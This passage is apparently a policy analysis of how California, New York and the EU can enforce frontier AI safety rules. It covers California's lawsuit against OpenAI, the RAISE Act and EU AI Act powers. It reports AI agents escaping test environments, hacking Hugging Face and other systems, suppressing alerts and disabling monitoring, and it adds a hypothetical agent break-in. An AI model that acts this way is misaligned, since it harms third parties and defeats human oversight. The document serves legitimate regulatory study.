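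The committee's power to halt a release is the closest thing to a stop order in these arrangements, but the committee is part of OpenAI. The state can hold the company to its commitments but cannot use the committee's power itself. The commitment on halting also covers releases, while the July attack came from internal tests. Bonta has no such agreement with Anthropic or Google.

| Tool | What the state must show | What it can obtain | Main limit |
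|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One of four listed violations by a large frontier developer | Civil penalty | No injunction in the penalty clause |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Injunction, penalties per violation, surrender of profits | Uncertain count of violations |
| Public nuisance | Substantial, unreasonable interference with a public right | Order to remove the danger | Hard to prove for internal tests |
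| Data-security law | Poor protection of personal information that the company holds | Penalties, injunction | Applies mainly to the company that was hacked |
| Restructuring agreement | Breach of a commitment by OpenAI | Enforcement of that commitment | Covers one developer |

### The case against OpenAI

Bonta's office opened its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. At the end of that month, it subpoenaed OpenAI for more detail about the security and risks of its models. The office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry was complying with California law.

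On November 16, less than seven weeks after the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the company sent the state only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) summarizes these allegations as obstructing the investigation.

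OpenAI disputes that description. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would keep doing so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Those reports contain much more than a smattering of information, but the company chose what to include, and an investigator needs to see what it left out.

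The attorney general's office could have gone to court just to enforce the subpoena. Because it filed a full lawsuit instead, it can now question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask a judge to compel the company to produce documents. But it also had to commit publicly to a theory of the case while OpenAI still held much of the evidence, which explains why the complaint alleges its facts "based on information and belief".

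#### What the state alleges

The caption cites the UCL and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Although California passed the first frontier AI law, the first major lawsuit there over a frontier model's behavior appears to rely on two much older laws.

For its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company removed protections during tests and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. For its danger claim, the state alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into databases of widely used code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records, as well as Hugging Face, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

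According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without a definition of "loss of control", it's hard to know how serious a typical case was, since the term could include both a break-in and an agent opening a forbidden web page. The admission shows that an investigation can uncover incidents that SB 53's reporting rules may not. OES had concluded that the best-known of these cases did not need to be reported.

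Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have found, Boone reported. Other developers have disclosed break-ins during tests. That doesn't excuse deceiving the public, but it could help OpenAI on the nuisance claim, where a court has to decide whether the company's conduct was unreasonable. But a court might also find that the usual practice is unreasonable, which could hurt the whole industry.

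OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed the problem by strengthening its safeguards after the incident. This matters because courts issue injunctions to prevent future violations. Bonta responds that the risk continues. According to Boone, Bonta points to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) says the suit also seeks damages, but the caption lists penalties and equitable relief, and the UCL does not provide for damages. The profits will be hard to calculate because an internal test earns no money. The state would have to connect OpenAI's income to its safety assurances or to the speed it gained by taking risks.

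#### Why not SB 53?

Bonta may have left SB 53 off the caption for practical reasons. Suing over a missing incident report would have meant contradicting OES. The penalty clause allows monetary penalties but not an injunction, which is the main thing he wants. OpenAI also promises little about internal use in its SB 53 framework, so a breach would be hard to prove.

SB 53 could still matter to the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles the SB 53 violation of not following a framework. If those policies are in the statutory framework, the state could use their breach as the unlawful practice under the UCL. If they are in the older Preparedness Framework or in internal documents, the state would have to argue that OpenAI deceived the public by saying one thing and doing another.

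### States without a frontier AI law

Other states acted on the Hugging Face incident before California did, and without a frontier AI statute. On August 3, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, 15 attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

The letter asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves and any staff complaints about safeguards. It warned that failing to preserve them could lead to sanctions in any lawsuit. It also told the company to "immediately cease and desist" from internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking, until it showed that it could run them safely.

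Only a court could have turned that demand into an order. The demand was also questionable, because developers use these tests to find out whether a model has dangerous hacking skills. A developer that stopped testing but kept training would know less about its models without making them any less capable. The demand is more reasonable given that the letter allowed tests to resume under proper control.

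Alabama, one of the 15, went further and on August 24 announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws (the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Even though California had SB 53, it served its own subpoena about five weeks after Alabama's announcement.

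A state can start an investigation under a general law, but may find it harder to win a case with one. Alabama has to show deception in trade, and a company can avoid such a claim by promising customers nothing about how it tests unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the risk from internal use, so California's attorney general can compare the framework with the company's conduct. This advantage will stay small as long as developers can write vague frameworks.

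### What a court can and cannot stop

SB 53 does not expressly empower any authority to block a release or stop a training run. If the Office of Emergency Services (OES) learned that a model was evading its developer's controls, it could pass the report to other agencies, but the developer could keep training or releasing the model. To stop the developer, the attorney general would have to ask a court for an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or nuisance law.

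Such an injunction could prohibit OpenAI from testing models with their safeguards removed on any network that can reach the internet, or require an independent monitor. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within days. When a statute provides for injunctions, as the UCL does, California courts presume that the harm to the public from waiting outweighs the harm to the defendant if the state shows that it will probably win. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and a laboratory in a close race with its rivals would certainly try to show this.

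Several limits remain:

- The attorney general has to know about the danger first. In July, even OpenAI's leaders did not know that agents had escaped until after the attack.
- The state needs a legal violation. A court can't halt a training run just because the resulting model might be dangerous, unless the danger amounts to a nuisance or the company has broken a law or misled people.
- An order binds the defendant and those acting with it, so rivals could continue the same practice.
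- The order has to be specific enough to obey. A judge can ban a certain kind of test but can't usefully order a company to "be safe".
- No order can recover model weights that a developer has already published.

Appeals can cause further delay. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order to do something new, such as building a monitoring system, but not an order to refrain from something. For example, California and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors, partly under the UCL and in the same San Francisco court. The judge granted a preliminary injunction in August, but it did not take effect while the companies appealed. They lost the appeal in October. In November, before they had to comply, voters approved a measure that exempted them.

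Three months to an injunction is fast for a court. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed about two and a half days.

### The ASSURE Act

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would rewrite SB 53.

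The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the main changes. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the bill, also describes the lower computing threshold in *RTFB* (2026).

| | SB 53 | ASSURE Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $500 million a year | Spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
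| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment before internal use | As the developer's framework provides | Required |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Assigned by the state and based inside large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | OES may issue them |

The new definition of a large developer would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, because it could hardly train a leading model on less than $100 million a year. SB 53's penalties don't apply to such a laboratory. The bill would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, and strengthen whistleblower protections. It would treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

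OES could issue an emergency order to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could stop the training of a model in an emergency. SB 53 does not grant this power, and OES would not have to sue before using it.

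#### Would it have helped in July?

An evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the June 27 security alert. OES would then have had 12 days to order a halt before the agents broke into outside systems.

But an outsider would first have had to recognize the alert as important when OpenAI's own staff judged that the test could go on. The letter from the 15 states quotes a Reuters report that the company's evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up, and a few evaluators would face the same problem. OES would then have had to decide quickly, on incomplete evidence, to interrupt one of the world's most valuable companies. In August, with far more evidence, it decided that the incident wasn't reportable, although it was applying a law much narrower than the bill.

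#### The arguments over the bill

Bauer-Kahan argues that most of what the public knows about recent incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports, and that accountability can't depend on their willingness to share. The OpenAI investigation supports her argument. Months after the attack, with subpoenas outstanding, the attorney general said he still did not have a full list of incidents. A state-assigned evaluator would not need to wait for a company to answer a subpoena.

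SB 53 has unusual support from inside the industry. Mowshowitz lists two OpenAI employees who welcomed it and a DeepMind researcher, Neel Nanda, who called it urgent and hoped Google would support it. All three were speaking for themselves, not their employers. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas is a co-author of the bill. Mowshowitz also reports that Attorney General Bonta's department, which has to enforce SB 53, is a formal co-sponsor.

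One objection is that heavy regulation protects the leading companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the strictest rules apply only to frontier laboratories and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That is mostly convincing, but a new company spending $100 million a year would have the same duties as Google with far fewer staff. Washenko (2026) notes in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would apply to more companies than existing law and would also cover how they develop models.

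Evaluators also create risks. They would know a laboratory's most valuable secrets, which makes them targets for spies and rival companies. Those who spend years inside one company may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Having the state assign evaluators makes them less dependent on the company but does not remove the risk that they will adopt its staff's views.

The emergency power will probably be the most controversial part. A mistaken halt could be expensive, since thousands of chips would stand idle. But developers regularly save a model's progress during training and can resume from the last saved version, so a short pause would lose days rather than the whole run. Expertise is a bigger problem, because OES mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and floods, and it would need people who can tell a dangerous model from a badly configured test. According to the table of contents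 in Mowshowitz's analysis, the bill includes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which could employ them if the legislature funds it.

Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, is more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research and development, and possibly cap how fast capabilities advance. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign either bill.

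## New York's oversight office and attorney general

California's ASSURE Act would let a state agency act against a developer without suing first. New York's RAISE Act already gives a limited power of this kind to the office it creates within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which can fine a large frontier developer that does not register. For breaches of the safety duties themselves, New York has to go to court, as California does.

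Many descriptions of the RAISE Act are out of date because they predate the March 2026 amendment (S8828). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a yearly independent audit and a duty to give the attorney general unredacted safety protocols. The final text, on the New York State Senate's website, contains neither. The attorney general would normally need a subpoena to see unredacted documents.

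In the final text, DFS "assesses" developers only in the sense of billing them for its costs. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI With Transparency & Reporting Rules* describes the DFS office as responsible for "assessing large frontier AI developers", which could be misread as evaluating them.

### The office inside DFS

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) now administers the RAISE Act, though the act doesn't name it. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the office to oversee the state's digital technology laws, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026).

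On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Still, the office has had little time to prepare for January.

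Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk are closed to the public, as in California, but the DFS office "shall consider" passing them to the attorney general. This duty is weak because the office can decide not to pass them on, though SB 53 does not require California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) even to consider doing so.

From January 1, 2028, a year later than OES, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymized information on incidents and any changes it recommends to the act. The act only requires the office to send the report to the governor and certain legislators, although WRFA calls it a public report.

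### Registration and fees

The registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to file their disclosure statements, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They must renew these statements every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially.

A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only those who own at least 50% of the developer. Few large listed companies have a majority owner, so a developer that goes public can drop most of its big investors from the form.

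The office must publish a list of registered developers, which could be more useful than the ownership data. California has no such list, and its attorney general would have to prove that a defendant is a large frontier developer. New York uses the same thresholds, so a company registered there would find it awkward to deny in a California court that it meets them. The filing would not show which of the company's models exceed 10^26 operations, unless the office asks for that on the form.

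Developers pay fees to cover the office's direct and indirect costs in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether a developer's share depends on its revenue, its computing power or the number of companies registered. Few companies meet the thresholds, so each may pay a noticeable part of the budget.

### When the 72 hours begin

A frontier developer of any size has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

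The passage of Hochul's press release on the December signing that the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) quotes mentioned only the formal-determination test. The reasonable-belief test matters more, because a company controls when it makes a formal determination. Under the reasonable-belief test, the deadline can pass while the company's lawyers are still discussing what to call the event.

The final text does not explicitly state that the earlier event governs. A developer could argue that it may wait for its own determination, but that would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect.

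If the RAISE Act had applied in July 2026 and the Hugging Face incident had been reportable, OpenAI's report to New York would have been due by July 23, counting from July 20. That is 12 days before California's deadline. New York could have argued for an earlier date, but only by showing that the early warnings supported a reasonable belief in a *critical safety incident*. Like SB 53, the act doesn't specify whose knowledge within the company counts.

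New York has a shorter deadline but uses California's definition of a reportable event, so its office could have decided, as OES did, that the hack did not qualify.

### What rules can the office write?

The act authorizes the office to issue regulations "as needed", a power that DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls broad. The office could use it to settle whose knowledge starts the reporting period, or how much a safety framework must contain to describe something "in detail".

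The office "may consider" further reporting and publication requirements, including information about what happened after an incident and the submission of safety frameworks to the office. This wording seems to let the office impose such requirements, since it is in a section on rulemaking authority and an agency doesn't need permission just to consider a rule. A developer might argue that the office can only consider them, but that reading seems strained.

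The office can use rules of this kind to require more information, but the act does not clearly authorize it to require safer models. Bond, Schoeneck & King noted that DFS's oversight would be narrower than the act's sponsors had hoped. One of those sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill in May 2026 that would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in committee, and it will lapse when the two-year legislative session finishes at the end of 2026.

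If the office tried to set such standards without a new law, developers would have a good argument against it. New York's highest court has struck down rules in which an agency settled a policy question that belonged to the legislature, most famously New York City's attempt to limit the size of sugary drinks, which it rejected in 2014. Spangler reports that Hochul suggested the state could look into an AI "kill switch", which would probably need legislation for the same reason.

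The office does not appear to have proposed any rules as of early December 2026. New York normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so the act will probably take effect without rules in place unless the office uses the state's emergency procedure.

### Who can act on a breach

On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features for children, and harmful intimate images. Those cases have identifiable victims, so they may well take up more of the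 unit's time than cases about inadequate safety frameworks.

| Breach by a large frontier developer | What the DFS office can do by itself | What requires a lawsuit by the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| No current disclosure statement, or false information in it | Fine of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing | Possibly the act's larger civil penalty; an injunction under other law |
| Unpaid share of the office's costs | Levy the amount owed, after notice and a hearing | An injunction under other law |
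| Missing framework, transparency report or risk summary | Ask for it; refer the matter | Civil penalty |
| Incident not reported on time | Ask about it; refer the matter | Civil penalty |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Refer the matter | Civil penalty |
| Failure to follow its own framework | Refer the matter | Civil penalty |

Each developer must name three people to receive inquiries from the office, but the act does not expressly require them to answer. It also gives the office no express power to inspect a laboratory.

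The RAISE Act sets civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It creates no private right to sue and has no injunction clause, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact. New York's attorney general has a strong remedy in section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which allows the office to issue subpoenas before suing and to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business.

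New York also recently widened its consumer-protection law. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the attorney general alone may now sue over unfair or abusive conduct, even if it is not aimed at consumers. The attorney general can also act to protect businesses and nonprofits, which could help a company in Hugging Face's position. Private plaintiffs can still sue only over deception.

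### If a developer does not register

Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified registration section, a large frontier developer in San Francisco would be operating unlawfully if it ignored the portal and kept selling chatbot subscriptions to New Yorkers after January 1.

The DFS office would notify the company, hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register. The office could not order the company to stop, so the chatbot would stay online.

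James could also seek the larger civil penalty, which applies when a developer fails to "publish or transmit" a required document. The company would reply that the act requires it to "file" the statement and sets a separate fine for failing to do so. Section 63(12) would be her better option, because the company would be breaking the law every day and with every New York customer. A judge could order the company to stop offering the model in the state until it registered.

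An unregistered developer cannot legally offer its model in New York, but in practice it could continue until a court stopped it. It could end the dispute at any time by completing the form and paying, so only a company that rejected the state's authority altogether would have much reason to let the case reach a court order.

The developer could instead avoid the act's form and fee by withdrawing from New York, but it would lose the state's banks, law firms and media companies as customers.

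### Is registration a licence?

Registration under the RAISE Act resembles a licence only in form. Since 2015, DFS has required most companies that deal in virtual currency in New York to hold a "BitLicense". It examines an applicant's finances, management and controls before granting one, and can later suspend or revoke it. The RAISE Act provides for no such examination and gives the office no power to revoke a registration.

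The office could make registration somewhat more demanding. For example, it could ask for a list of the developer's frontier models and treat an incomplete form as not filed. But it could not reject a complete form, however alarming the answers were.

### Does DFS's record make it a stronger supervisor?

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI. According to GRC Report, DFS's acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, has presented the new office as an extension of the department's work in finance.

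The department has relevant experience. Its cybersecurity rule for financial companies, in force since 2017, requires them to report certain incidents within 72 hours. DFS has also worked with the attorney general on data security cases. In November 2024 the two offices announced that the insurer GEICO would pay $9.75 million over poor data security, after hackers stole the driver's license numbers of about 116,000 New Yorkers.

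DFS licenses insurers and banks but not AI developers. It can examine an insurer's records and threaten its right to do business, which gives the insurer a good reason to settle. DFS can also act quickly against companies it has authorized. In February 2023 it ordered Paxos, a trust company it had chartered, to stop issuing a digital token tied to the dollar, and Paxos complied. The RAISE Act gives DFS no comparable power over a frontier model.

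The department's record is therefore better evidence that it can handle confidential reports and write workable rules than that it can make a developer obey. It has an advantage over OES on the first two tasks, because OES mainly deals with natural disasters. The department may also help other states. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

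DFS also has some indirect influence because it supervises many of the developers' customers. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model may require them to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. Its cybersecurity rule also requires them to check the security of their suppliers. A developer that wants to sell to these companies may therefore have to answer their questions about its safeguards, even where the RAISE Act does not require it to answer the state's.

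## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

Unlike New York's DFS office, the European Commission can fine a developer for not answering its questions. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to test a model and request its removal from the European market, all without first going to court.

According to the European Commission, the rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce them, which it does through the AI Office. National regulators may ask the Commission to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU privacy law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.

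Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The delay matters little for frontier models, because companies replace them every few months.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Commission can fine providers for breaching their duties under the AI Act, mainly those in Article 53, which covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55, which covers those with systemic risk. Breaching the Code of Practice is not in itself a breach of the law. Providers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that they would get from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request.

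If a signatory departs from its own framework, the departure is only evidence that it failed to assess and mitigate systemic risk, whereas in California it would itself be a violation. The signatory can reply that it reduced the risk in some other way. But a provider gains less from promising little than it would in California, because the Commission can find that a weak framework falls short of Article 55 even if the provider fully complied with it.

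Signing the Code mainly affects how the Commission treats a provider. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other providers should expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory would hope for a lower fine, but the Act does not guarantee one.

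Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has the same statutory duties as the signatories, but it may prefer to defend its own methods of compliance rather than make specific commitments that the Commission could hold against it.

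xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the Code's copyright rules. It can therefore rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties on systemic risk, as OpenAI does, but must show in other ways that it meets its duties on documentation and copyright. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists the company as X, its social network.

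### Requests for information: Article 91

The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a violation, so it can routinely send the same questions to every provider. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

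A request for information must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law on competition, a company must hand over documents and facts but need not admit to an infringement. The same limit probably applies to these requests.

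A provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 101*, applies this ceiling to every ground for a fine, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access to a model.

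### Evaluations of the model: Article 92

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission demand a model's source code and weights, and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. They can have every level of access that the company's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it.

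The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. A provider that saw the tests could train its model to pass them.

METR's staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses it access, up to the same maximum as for refusing information. It must give the provider its reasons for the request and a deadline for granting access, and the provider can object to an outside expert it believes is not independent.

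The Commission could have trouble finding independent experts. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert had with the provider, or with another provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models work for organizations with such contracts. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, sits on the Scientific Panel, and Apollo has an agreement to assess OpenAI's models. The rule doesn't automatically exclude him, but OpenAI's competitors could object if he evaluated their models.

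### Mitigation, restriction and recall: Article 93

The Commission can ask a provider to take three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate", in the words of the European Commission's text of Article 93:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
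- restricting a model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk and serious incidents. The Commission therefore has to evaluate a model before it can require the company to reduce a systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall does not mention an evaluation, so, oddly, the strongest measure has the fewest written conditions. But EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, and a court would be unlikely to uphold a recall based on little evidence.

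Before the Commission requests a measure, the provider can use a structured dialogue to offer binding commitments on systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can declare that there are no further grounds for action. EU competition authorities have long settled cases this way.

Article 94 also gives the provider procedural rights taken from the EU's general law on product safety checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act without hearing from the provider.

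The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93. In urgent cases, the implementing act also allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must have made a preliminary finding of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious harm. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the AI Act authorized the Commission to write procedures for imposing fines and did not expressly mention interim bans.

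All of these restrictions concern the European market, so they would not stop a company in San Francisco from training a model or using it internally. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was never on sale, so the Commission had nothing to withdraw. Recall works best for a model that the company runs on its own servers, because the company can cut off European customers within hours. It would do little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

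### Fines: Article 101

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks a relevant duty in the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- does not carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- does not give access for an evaluation.

Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can see the Commission's file, although only its outside advisers may read other companies' confidential documents. The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

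The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Investigative steps, such as a request for information, restart the period, up to a total of ten years. California's attorney general may have only one year to seek a penalty under SB 53.

Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it lists the factors for setting the amount of a penalty, but does not give the Commission the power to impose them. In competition cases, the Commission can impose such payments for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. Under the AI Act, it seems able to impose only a single fine, which puts less pressure on a company that has already decided not to cooperate.

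### An incomplete incident report, step by step

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has signed the Code and sells its model in Europe. A Belgian software company offers an agent built on the model. In February 2027 the agent breaks into a parcel company's systems and copies the delivery records of 200,000 people. Nobody is injured. The developer's monitoring tool had flagged similar behavior two weeks earlier, but staff dismissed the alert.

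The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer meets the deadline but leaves the alert out of its first report. The omission is not necessarily an infringement yet, because the Code expects a company to add information in later reports as it learns more.

The AI Office notices that the report does not explain why the agent attacked, and raises this in an informal technical dialogue with the developer. The developer presents its new safeguards but does not mention the alert. It could have declined to answer without being fined for it.

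The Commission formally requests, under Article 91, every monitoring alert from the month before the break-in. The developer leaves out the important one. The Belgian company, which had heard about that alert from one of the developer's engineers, then contacts the AI Office through the office's channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

The developer's position is now much worse. The Commission may have to argue about how much detail Article 55 requires in an incident report, but it can prove the reply was incomplete by comparing it with the alert it left out. It would also have to show that the omission was at least negligent.

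The developer's answers were insufficient, so the AI Office consults the Board and demands access to the model to evaluate it. Its evaluators find that the model still attacks outside systems in some tests.

The developer offers to disable the relevant functions in Europe until outside testers confirm a fix. The Commission makes the offer binding. If the developer had offered nothing, the Commission could have requested the same restriction, or ordered interim measures if another attack seemed likely.

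To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings over the incomplete reply and the inadequate incident report, sends its preliminary findings and considers the developer's response. It could do this even after accepting the developer's commitments, because they address the risk from the model and do not excuse a misleading answer. The developer would probably argue that accepting them had closed the whole matter.

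California would have much less to work with:

| Stage | European Commission | California, on the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Required under Article 55 | Probably not required, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion |
| Finding the missing alert | Formal request, with a fine for an incomplete answer | Subpoena from the attorney general, which a court can enforce |
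| Testing the model | Access down to the weights | No such power in SB 53 |
| Limiting the model | Binding commitments, restriction, recall or interim measures | Injunction from a court under older laws |
| Financial penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, if the state can prove one |

California has some advantages, though. Its attorney general can question under oath the engineer who dismissed the alert, while Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express power to compel testimony. A judge can also punish a company for contempt if it keeps defying an order. If the developer had publicly stated that it had no warning of the attack, the state might have a claim for deception, even though the incident was not reportable.

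### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and says the requests show that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

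The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request but can't give misleading answers. The AI Act doesn't distinguish simple requests from other requests, so providers would be unwise to treat these as optional.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the first use of the new powers that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October she named the main safety topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

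#### The response to the summer's incidents

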